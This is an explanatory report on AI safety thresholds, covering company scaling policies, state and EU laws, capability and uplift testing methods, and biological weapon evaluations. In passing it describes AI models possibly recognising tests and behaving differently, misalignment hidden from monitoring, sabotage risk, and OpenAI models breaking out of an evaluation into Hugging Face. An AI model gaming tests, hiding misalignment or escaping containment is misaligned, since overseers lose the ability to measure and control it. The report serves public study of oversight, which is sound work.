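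Despite this gap, Anthropic has acted on hacking risks. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of the model's hacking skills, even though its scaling policy did not require this. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for mandatory testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A company can hold back a model without a written threshold, but having one gives outsiders a standard to cite if the company decides differently next time.

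The companies also disagree about persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, defined the Critical level of persuasion as the ability to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, partly on the grounds that society as a whole had to respond. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society would have to respond but replied that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". This is a good reply, because hospitals and public health agencies also have to prepare for biological attacks, but OpenAI still tracks biology. A better reason for dropping persuasion is that the damage is difficult to measure.

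Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation, covering models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The EU's code of practice also lists harmful manipulation and cyber offence among the risks that companies must assess. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, so each has promised to examine a risk that its best-known safety policy leaves out. Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in separate documents.

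### Why Anthropic gave up fixed safety levels

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to introduce a specific set of safeguards if a model reached a given ability. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank, because it did not yet know what more capable models would need. The second version allowed Anthropic to release a model if it was far enough below the thresholds that ASL-2 safeguards were appropriate, or if it had passed a threshold and Anthropic had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing further.

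Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly worked. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version in February, it said the policy's safety levels had led it to build better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

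The thresholds were much harder to apply than Anthropic had expected. Several models came close to a threshold, and the company could not tell whether they had crossed it. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more capable models arrived before the studies ended. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. But it had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and uncertain results were a weak basis for persuading them.

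The fixed rules also caused smaller problems. According to Anthropic's published change notes (2026), the company once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline because its staff wanted more time to draw out the models' full abilities. The delay improved the tests, and the company later lengthened the interval to six months.

Anthropic also feared that it could not meet the higher levels alone. It cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which grades the security of AI models from SL1 to SL5. Security at SL5 should withstand priority operations by the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it said this would defeat the purpose. It now uses ASLs only to describe safeguards already in place.

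For future models, Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, and lets them choose the safeguards that support it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes such an argument about misaligned AI in eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Later claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if some forms of misalignment were present. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Dividing the argument into claims lets readers challenge each one and see how much of the conclusion depends on it.

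But arguments are harder to enforce than checklists. Anyone can check whether a company has installed a filter, but only an expert with access to confidential evidence can judge whether hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can also ask for a review.

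### One company's plans and a whole industry's needs

The third version also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks every leading developer should do. The reason is a collective action problem. Total risk depends on all developers, so if one stops to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. The company that stopped also loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

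For the most advanced biological and chemical threats, Anthropic plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which even a well-funded and well-staffed group should be unlikely to get past a model's safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with a stolen copy. Meeting that standard probably means security close to RAND's SL4. For automated research, the recommendations even include controls on the company's own chief executive.

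Anthropic would hold itself to something like the stricter standard in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards match theirs. These promises are sensible, but neither covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, the company promises only to seriously consider a pause.

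Under Anthropic's policy, if the company thinks that AI systems like its own create a high level of risk across the industry, and it goes ahead partly because competitors would create much of that risk anyway, it must say so publicly and compare its safeguards with theirs. When this reasoning plays a major role, both the board and the trust must approve the decision. OpenAI requires itself to make a similar public admission if it relaxes its safeguards.

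### What the laws define

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It links this risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and to large effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, but sets no casualty figure. The law presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, though it may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for example because of how many people use it.

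California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define the harm much more precisely. Under the California law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

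| Law | Models and companies it covers | Harm it defines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Large effects on health, safety, security, rights or society; no number | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident | In force since January 2026 |
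| New York RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | Passed and amended; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Because of the condition about human oversight, an attack on a hospital may fall outside the cyber part of California's definition if a criminal directs the model through each step, even if the attack injures more than 50 people. The same attack is covered if the model carries it out by itself. The weapons part of the definition covers expert help given to a human, so the law is stricter about helping someone planning a poisoning than about helping a hacker.

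New York's law was originally tougher in that it prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of large-scale harm. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 set the threshold for that harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amended law covers smaller disasters, because it adopts California's lower casualty figure, but it drops the prohibition.

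Neither state limits how capable a model may become. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic abilities, explain how they test for them, and follow what they have published. A company can comply by setting a lax threshold and following it, but if it sets a strict threshold and fails to follow it, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives cautious companies some reason to keep their commitments vague.

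The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and they may not proceed if it is not. Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, but the Commission can ask it to defend that decision. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

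These definitions of disaster differ widely in scale. An AI-run cyberattack that seriously injured 60 people would be catastrophic under California's law. It would fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and even further short of what Anthropic calls "catastrophic" in its policy. Anthropic says it uses the word in its plain meaning, not the legal one. When a company says a model poses little catastrophic risk, readers need to know which definition the company is using.

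### Who should choose the acceptable risk?

Companies currently make most of this choice themselves, and they offer several reasons for keeping at least the details flexible. They have the best information about their models, and a test that works well one year can be useless the next. Axios quotes Amodei as saying that AI advances "at a lightning pace" while legislation moves very slowly. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recommends agreeing on some safeguards now and strengthening the rules as abilities grow. These are good arguments against writing test procedures into a statute, but much weaker arguments for letting a company decide how much danger the public must accept, since that decision takes no special knowledge of neural networks.

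The critics' main objection is that the people who decide also profit from release. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive has a large say in whether the company's safeguards are sufficient. The companies can also change a threshold as their models approach it. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold twice and its threshold for novel weapons once. It published each change and says that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so the revisions may well be honest attempts at clarity, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they are. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that government must have the final authority to set standards and must penalise developers that fail to deal with serious risks.

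The leading companies now accept part of this. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to have the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but without "overly broad or heavy-handed" powers. So the argument is now about how broad those powers should be.

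That dispute became public in October 2026, when Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the risk would also have to be imminent, and that critics accused Anthropic of letting technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts".

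California's law uses the same figures to decide which risks a company must plan for and report on, whereas the draft would use them to limit when the government may intervene. Requiring a disaster to be imminent would restrict the government further, probably more than the casualty figure does. Before a model's release, when blocking it would do the most good, officials would have trouble showing that a disaster was imminent.

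Governments can also draw lines badly. ARI (2026) says the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers cannot plan for limits they have not seen, and voters cannot judge whether those limits are too strict or too loose. ARI also counts three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell's Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls such a patchwork costly and confusing and wants a single federal law to replace it. Companies would find one standard easier to follow, but if Congress overrode the state laws with a weaker one, the country would lose its few binding duties.

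In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building ever better AI systems), and a managed pace for the most advanced models. Anthropic also began to act on its own. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause requires a sacrifice, which suggests that the company means what it says, but it is voluntary, so Anthropic can also decide when to end it. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met with little enthusiasm outside the company.

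OpenAI has proposed a series of limits shared by the leading developers, who would have to show that they had adequate safeguards at each one before going further (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a limit. Perplexity is easy to measure, like compute, and it reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. However, it doesn't specifically measure a model's ability to help with weapons or hacking, and scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and scoring method. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit would be set or what a developer must do to pass.

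Shared limits would also need a testing body with enough staff. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a plan for compulsory testing of models before release by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. Under that plan, CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if the tests were unfinished by a deadline, so an understaffed agency would have let models through before it finished testing them. The institute suggested that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five leading developers to examine, and that it could possibly do them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

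## How is a model tested against a threshold?

Company and government testers start with a threshold written in words and have to turn it into a test. To apply Anthropic's threshold for a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, they have to decide who counts as having such training, which tasks can safely stand in for building a weapon, and how much help is significant. If the model does badly, they also have to work out whether it lacks the ability or the test was flawed.

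### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a company sets its threshold at the point where a model would let a criminal gang with no skilled programmers lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. Testers might take seven steps to decide whether a model has reached that point.

1. They write a threat model. The gang has $20,000, three months and ordinary computer skills, and it wants to reach the servers that hold patients' records.
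2. Security experts identify the bottleneck, the step at which such gangs usually fail. Here it might be getting from one employee's laptop to the servers.
3. Testers build a copy of a hospital network, set the model that task, and write down in advance what result would count as success.
4. They elicit the model's full ability, which means giving it suitable tools, plenty of time and several attempts, and reducing its tendency to refuse.
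5. They compare the result with what people can do, both professional hackers and volunteers who resemble the gang.
6. Experts judge how far the result would carry over to a real hospital, where security staff might notice the intrusion.
7. Someone with the authority to delay the release decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

An early mistake can invalidate the later steps. If the experts choose the wrong bottleneck, even a perfect test of it won't show whether the gang could succeed.

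Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, turned a threshold into a test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They explain that earlier studies defined non-experts, baselines and scoring too differently to be easily compared. The team therefore set a maximum level of education for participants in each field and, except in the nuclear field, a minimum. In chemistry, a participant needed at least one college-level course but could not have completed a degree in the subject. Every attack scenario had to aim at 100 or more casualties, and the model's help counted only if it clearly improved on what people could do with public tools. Because these criteria are explicit, critics can dispute specific choices, and could reasonably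 object that a chemistry graduate is a more worrying attacker than a student.

To limit conflicts of interest, most developers keep their testers separate from the teams that build the models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). Some also separate the testers from whoever makes the final decision, or record their methods and scoring rules before testing so that nobody can adjust the criteria to fit the results. The Forum, whose members are the developers themselves, adds that strict rules can backfire because flaws in a new test often appear only once the test is under way.

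### Three types of assessment

The Forum describes three common types of assessment, which differ mainly in cost and realism. Developers often start with the cheapest and move on if the result is inconclusive, though they may also run several at once.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the company has already evaluated. It relies mostly on automated benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and takes a few days. If the new model scores consistently lower in biology than a model the company considered safe without special safeguards, the company can reasonably conclude that the new one is safe enough too. If the scores are similar, it can apply the safeguards that worked for the older model. But if the company misjudged the older model, it may misjudge the new one too. The comparison is also less reliable near a threshold, where a small gain in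 score might accompany a large gain in what an attacker can do. It can also miss new abilities, such as operating a computer, that the old benchmarks did not measure.

Benchmarks also stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that fixed hacking exercises no longer capture how the best models behave in realistic settings. It quotes a warning from Stanford's annual AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

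In a bottleneck assessment, testers look for a specific ability that should be necessary to cause the harm. They often use human experts for comparison. If a novice using the model still performs well below an expert, the Forum treats this as evidence that the bottleneck remains, because it assumes that serious danger begins near expert level. The assessment can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the results are worrying. Testers can make mistakes by choosing the wrong bottleneck or by examining each model alone. An attacker might combine one model that produces good ideas with another that is better at practical details, even though each fails the test by itself.

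A threat simulation covers much of an attack from beginning to end. In hacking, the model might attack a mock network on its own. In biology, some novices might attempt harmless equivalents of the real steps with the model, and others without it. Because the simulation covers many steps, its result depends less on whether the experts guessed the right bottleneck. The Forum considers it the most direct measure of risk that is widely available.

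A simulation still differs from a real attack. Legal and safety limits force researchers to use substitutes, and the organisers of a biology trial usually provide the laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, all of which a real attacker would have to find. Success in a simulation may therefore exaggerate the danger, but failure may also understate it, because a slightly different scenario or more participants might have produced a success. Simulations of hacking also need secure containment, which OpenAI's evaluation lacked when its models broke into Hugging Face. The Forum suggests that developers might run the most expensive studies only occasionally, to check the general level of risk, rather than for every model.

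### Controlled trials and how many people they need

In a randomised controlled trial of uplift, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. This makes the groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

Gupta and colleagues compared three groups. One planned an attack using only public tools, another used the model from the start, and a third planned without the model and then revised the plan with its help. This let them measure separately how much the model helped people create a plan and improve one. Experts graded each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group it came from.

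By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions in all four weapons areas, but the trial confirmed a material improvement in people's plans only for radiological weapons. A company whose threshold is expert-level instructions might therefore have to act in four areas, while one whose threshold is uplift would have to act in one. The trial measured only written plans, and someone with a plan would still have much to do to build a working weapon.

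*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices access to several models for computer-based biology tasks. It compared experts, novices without AI, novices with AI, and models working alone. Including the models alone is useful because if they score higher than the novices who use them, the novices are not getting the most out of them and may do better with practice.

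Running an experiment on a product that people use every day creates other problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that members of the comparison group may use a chatbot anyway, and that a company may update the model during the experiment. If the comparison group uses AI, the model will look less useful than it is.

Rare successes create a further difficulty, because they make it hard to distinguish a real effect from luck. Suppose 5% of people succeed without the model, and researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 10%. They choose a significance level of 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people they need in each group is:

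n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²

Here a is 0.05, b is 0.10 and m is their average, 0.075. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and power. With the unrounded values, the top of the fraction is about 1.086 and the bottom is 0.0025, so the trial needs 435 people in each group, or 870 in total. Bhandari, Petrisor and Schemitsch (2007), in *Outcome measurements in orthopedic*, use the same percentages in an example about ankle fractures and get 433 with the rounded values.

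If the model doubled the success rate, about 22 people in one group and 44 in the other would succeed. A trial with only 75 people in each group would detect the same doubling about one time in five. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a 153-person laboratory trial that found no significant difference between the groups, but few participants in either group finished the work, and a trial of that size could have missed a real difference.

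Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer people. *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, a reference table from MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge, gives 201 people per group for a rise from 10% to 20% and 64 for a rise from 10% to 30%. The 2026 guidelines recommend a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect, which would raise the number for the original example from 435 to 738.

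Researchers can also get more information from each person by grading the work on a scale instead of recording only success or failure. Bhandari and colleagues describe a review of bone surgery trials in which 37% of those with a continuous measure had adequate statistical power, compared with about 19% of those with a yes-or-no outcome. But a plan with a higher grade may still fail.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes people's behaviour rather than pursue statistical power, because regulators and designers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that depends on a single answer. Such descriptions would help engineers design safeguards. But the companies' own frameworks require them to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and for that they also need some idea of how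 large the effect is.

### Elicitation and safety buffers

A tester who accepts a model's first answer may badly underestimate what the model can do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the tester asks the model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, in which the model makes several attempts and the tester keeps the best. A model that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, but it began to track such gaps systematically.

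Refusals can also hide an ability. A model that refuses to answer a question about explosives may still be able to answer it, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. Developers therefore keep versions that rarely refuse, and sometimes train them further in the skill being tested. How much effort testers should put into drawing out an ability depends on the threat model, because a foreign intelligence service can put much more work into a model than a small gang can.

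The newest evidence suggests that a model's test results depend partly on how long testers let it work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared results at different token budgets using the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled human's time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. When AISI raised the budget for narrow hacking tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million without changing the models, its estimate for the best ones rose from about 2 hours to 14.

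About 8% of the tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens. A low limit affects long tasks most, since a model needs more tokens for work that takes people longer. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. In an earlier study of simulated attacks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The person running the model needed no special technical skill to get this gain.

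Testing with a low budget can also understate progress. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, and combined the results with AISI's data on hacking. They gave the models between ten and a thousand times the usual budget and let them submit answers repeatedly. Newer models usually gained more from the extra budget than older ones. In AISI's hacking tests, the trend among the best models of the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

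Extra computing power does not help on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual computing limit. AISI thinks the gains are largest when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. Checking was easy in the hacking tests because the software showed whether an attempt had succeeded. That seems realistic for hacking, since an intruder usually knows whether a break-in has worked, but someone growing a virus might wait weeks to find out. Large gains in hacking are therefore weak evidence that similar gains will occur in biology.

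Testers also have to leave a safety buffer, a margin between a model's measured ability and the threshold that is wide enough to cover improvements before the next test. Anthropic's original policy mentioned a buffer that would allow for a sixfold increase in scale. In 2024, the company conceded that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its methods. It relied on past observations and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly at the time, but said it might need numerical predictions in future.

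AISI's results make it harder to set a buffer, because a larger budget alone multiplied the estimated time horizon by seven. The buffer has to cover improvements in how people use the existing model as well as the arrival of a better one. The Forum suggests either leaving room for better techniques or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. A time limit seems safer for hacking, because nobody can be confident how much room to leave.

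### Why ruling out and ruling in need different evidence

Testers may try to show that a model is above the threshold (ruling it in) or below it (ruling it out). One set of tasks rarely works well for both.

| Test | If the model fails | If the model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| An easy task that any sufficiently dangerous model could do | Good evidence that it is below the threshold, if testers have elicited its abilities well | Weak evidence that it is above |
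| A hard, realistic task that covers most of the harm | Weak evidence that it is below | Good evidence that it is above |

A model that breaks into a realistic, well-defended network even once has proved that it can, and OpenAI's findings about Astra are evidence of this kind. Showing that a model lacks this ability takes many more attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success would still fail 60 independent attempts in a row about one time in twenty. To rule out a success rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence, testers would need to see about 3,000 attempts all fail. Rates this low matter if an attacker can easily retry many times. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a long run of failures is not conclusive.

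These difficulties affect many of the safety cases that companies write before a release. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that these cases often depend on what a model fails to do in tests. The paper recommends gradual improvements but concludes that the fundamental limitations remain unsolved.

When a model passes every easy test, as Anthropic's did in biology, the developer loses its simplest way of ruling out danger. It can then build harder tests, run a long trial, rely more on expert opinion, or act as though the model has crossed the threshold. The last option may restrict honest users unnecessarily, but the company doesn't have to defend a verdict it cannot prove. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI treats GPT-5 as having High capability in biology and chemistry.

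Anthropic has faced the same difficulty with automated AI research. In February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold but said "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The assessments were also more subjective than it would have liked. It had therefore promised to publish a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible response to an unclear result, because Anthropic can take the extra precaution without first proving that a model has crossed the threshold.

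Unclear cases require expert judgement, but outsiders need to see how that judgement is made. In its account of o3, an earlier model, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. It reported four tests of biological knowledge and problem-solving. o3 did well on one that was becoming too easy, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticises OpenAI for not explaining how these results led to its conclusion, or what results would have changed its mind. OpenAI may have had good reasons for its conclusion, since knowledge alone does not give someone laboratory skills. But a company that does not say beforehand which results would cross the threshold can explain away almost any score.

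### How late could a warning come?

Even good tests may miss the moment when an AI model crosses a threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a simple mathematical model of this problem in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5, and assume AI moves up one level at each step. Each test targets one level. An AI system never passes a test above its true level, but it may fail one below it. Testers take the highest level they detect as their estimate, so they can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it.

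The key quantity is sensitivity, a measure of how thoroughly the tests cover each level. If sensitivity is constant, the chance that the crossing is still unnoticed is e^(−k × d), where k is the sensitivity and d is how far the AI system has moved past the threshold. With a threshold at level 5 and a sensitivity of 0.5, the chance that the crossing is still unnoticed at level 10 is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. The researchers compare this case with one where the tests are four times as sensitive and one where testing almost stops above level 6.

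| Tests | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay when testers do notice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 steps |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, then very weak | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, then very weak | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

The delay in the last row is shorter than the 1.5 steps for tests that are weak throughout, but only because it leaves out the 40% of cases in which nobody ever notices the crossing. If the threshold lies above the level where testing drops off, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80%, even when the tests at lower levels are strong. Putting nearly all the effort into the highest levels also works badly, because testers lose track of progress and may get their first warning well after the crossing.

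Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate of AI's abilities and tests for more serious dangers. They also warn that testers who start late have to build more tests in less time and know less about how quickly the danger is growing. This advice seems sound even though the numbers are only illustrations. The researchers acknowledge that real sensitivities are hard to estimate and that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. For example, a model can be excellent at hacking and poor at laboratory work, so danger does not lie on one scale.

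The assumption that tests never give false alarms also leaves out the effects of competition. Companies competing to release models first have less time to build difficult tests, and a team close to a deadline may find reasons to dismiss a worrying result. Bova and colleagues list this kind of motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing. A company could then promptly detect that a model has crossed a threshold and still treat it as safer than it is.

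## Can AI models help people make biological weapons?

AI companies have tested for this danger more than for almost any other, but experts still don't agree on the answer. Current models outscore virologists on written tests. However, in a laboratory study, beginners with AI help were no more likely to finish the work than beginners without it. The companies have added safeguards without waiting for proof that they are needed.

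In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic treated chemical weapons as a lower priority than diseases that could cause a pandemic. An attacker would probably need many separate chemical attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has a lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons that already exist and a higher one for new ones. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. The higher threshold concerns well-resourced teams. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic assumes that such teams could already make known weapons, so AI would add little unless they wanted a new one. Mowshowitz mostly rejects this distinction,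 arguing that making an attack much easier matters even if the group could have managed it anyway.

In March 2025, Anthropic added a higher threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By February 2026 the wording also covered other well-supported groups, and the company rewrote the threshold again on 26 May 2026.

| | Before 26 May 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
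|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the model does | Significantly helps the team to obtain and use a weapon | Replaces scarce expertise, so that the team need not recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| Possible damage | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |
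| Comparison | None stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, released two days later, Anthropic called the change a clarification. It believed its earlier arguments for placing models below the threshold would work equally well under the new definition.

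The revision makes the threshold easier to reach in one way, since a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. But the model has to do more, since one that let an expert team work twice as fast could "significantly help" the team without replacing anyone on it.

The change in wording mattered almost immediately. In June, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5, could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and materially increase their chances of success. It still placed the model below the threshold because Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expert. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had trouble reaching the same verdict unless it thought the resulting weapons would not be far more damaging than COVID-19. The new wording may well describe the company's real concern better, but it is a bigger change than the word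 "clarification" suggests.

The commentator Mowshowitz considers AI replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about a definition that leaves out every other route. Mowshowitz also expects AI companies to rewrite or get around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. Mowshowitz would prefer that they keep to the original rule even when it seems unnecessary, because a commitment is meant to bind a company that is in a hurry to release a model.

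### Better scores than virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known written test in this field. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety built it from multiple-choice questions about practical virology, many with images. The questions cover problems virologists face when experiments go wrong, which textbooks often leave out. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test.

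| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 39.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% |

Anthropic regards any score at or above the experts' average as notable. Every model in its February comparison passed that mark, including some it considered too weak to need its stronger safeguards. It now uses the test mainly to track the trend.

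The scores are good evidence that models can provide knowledge that many specialists lack. They are weaker evidence that models can help someone make a weapon, because multiple-choice questions don't test laboratory skill. A person who gets a correct explanation from a model of why a culture died may still be unable to keep the next one alive.

### The precautions of 2025

Anthropic also ran a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

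The internet group scored 25%, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11 points), and people with the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (±13 points). The uplift was 1.7 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Anthropic had set its threshold for concern at 2.8 times, equivalent to a score of 70%. Opus 4 fell short, but 70% was within its margin of error, while Sonnet 4's margin reached only 53%. Even with Opus 4, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

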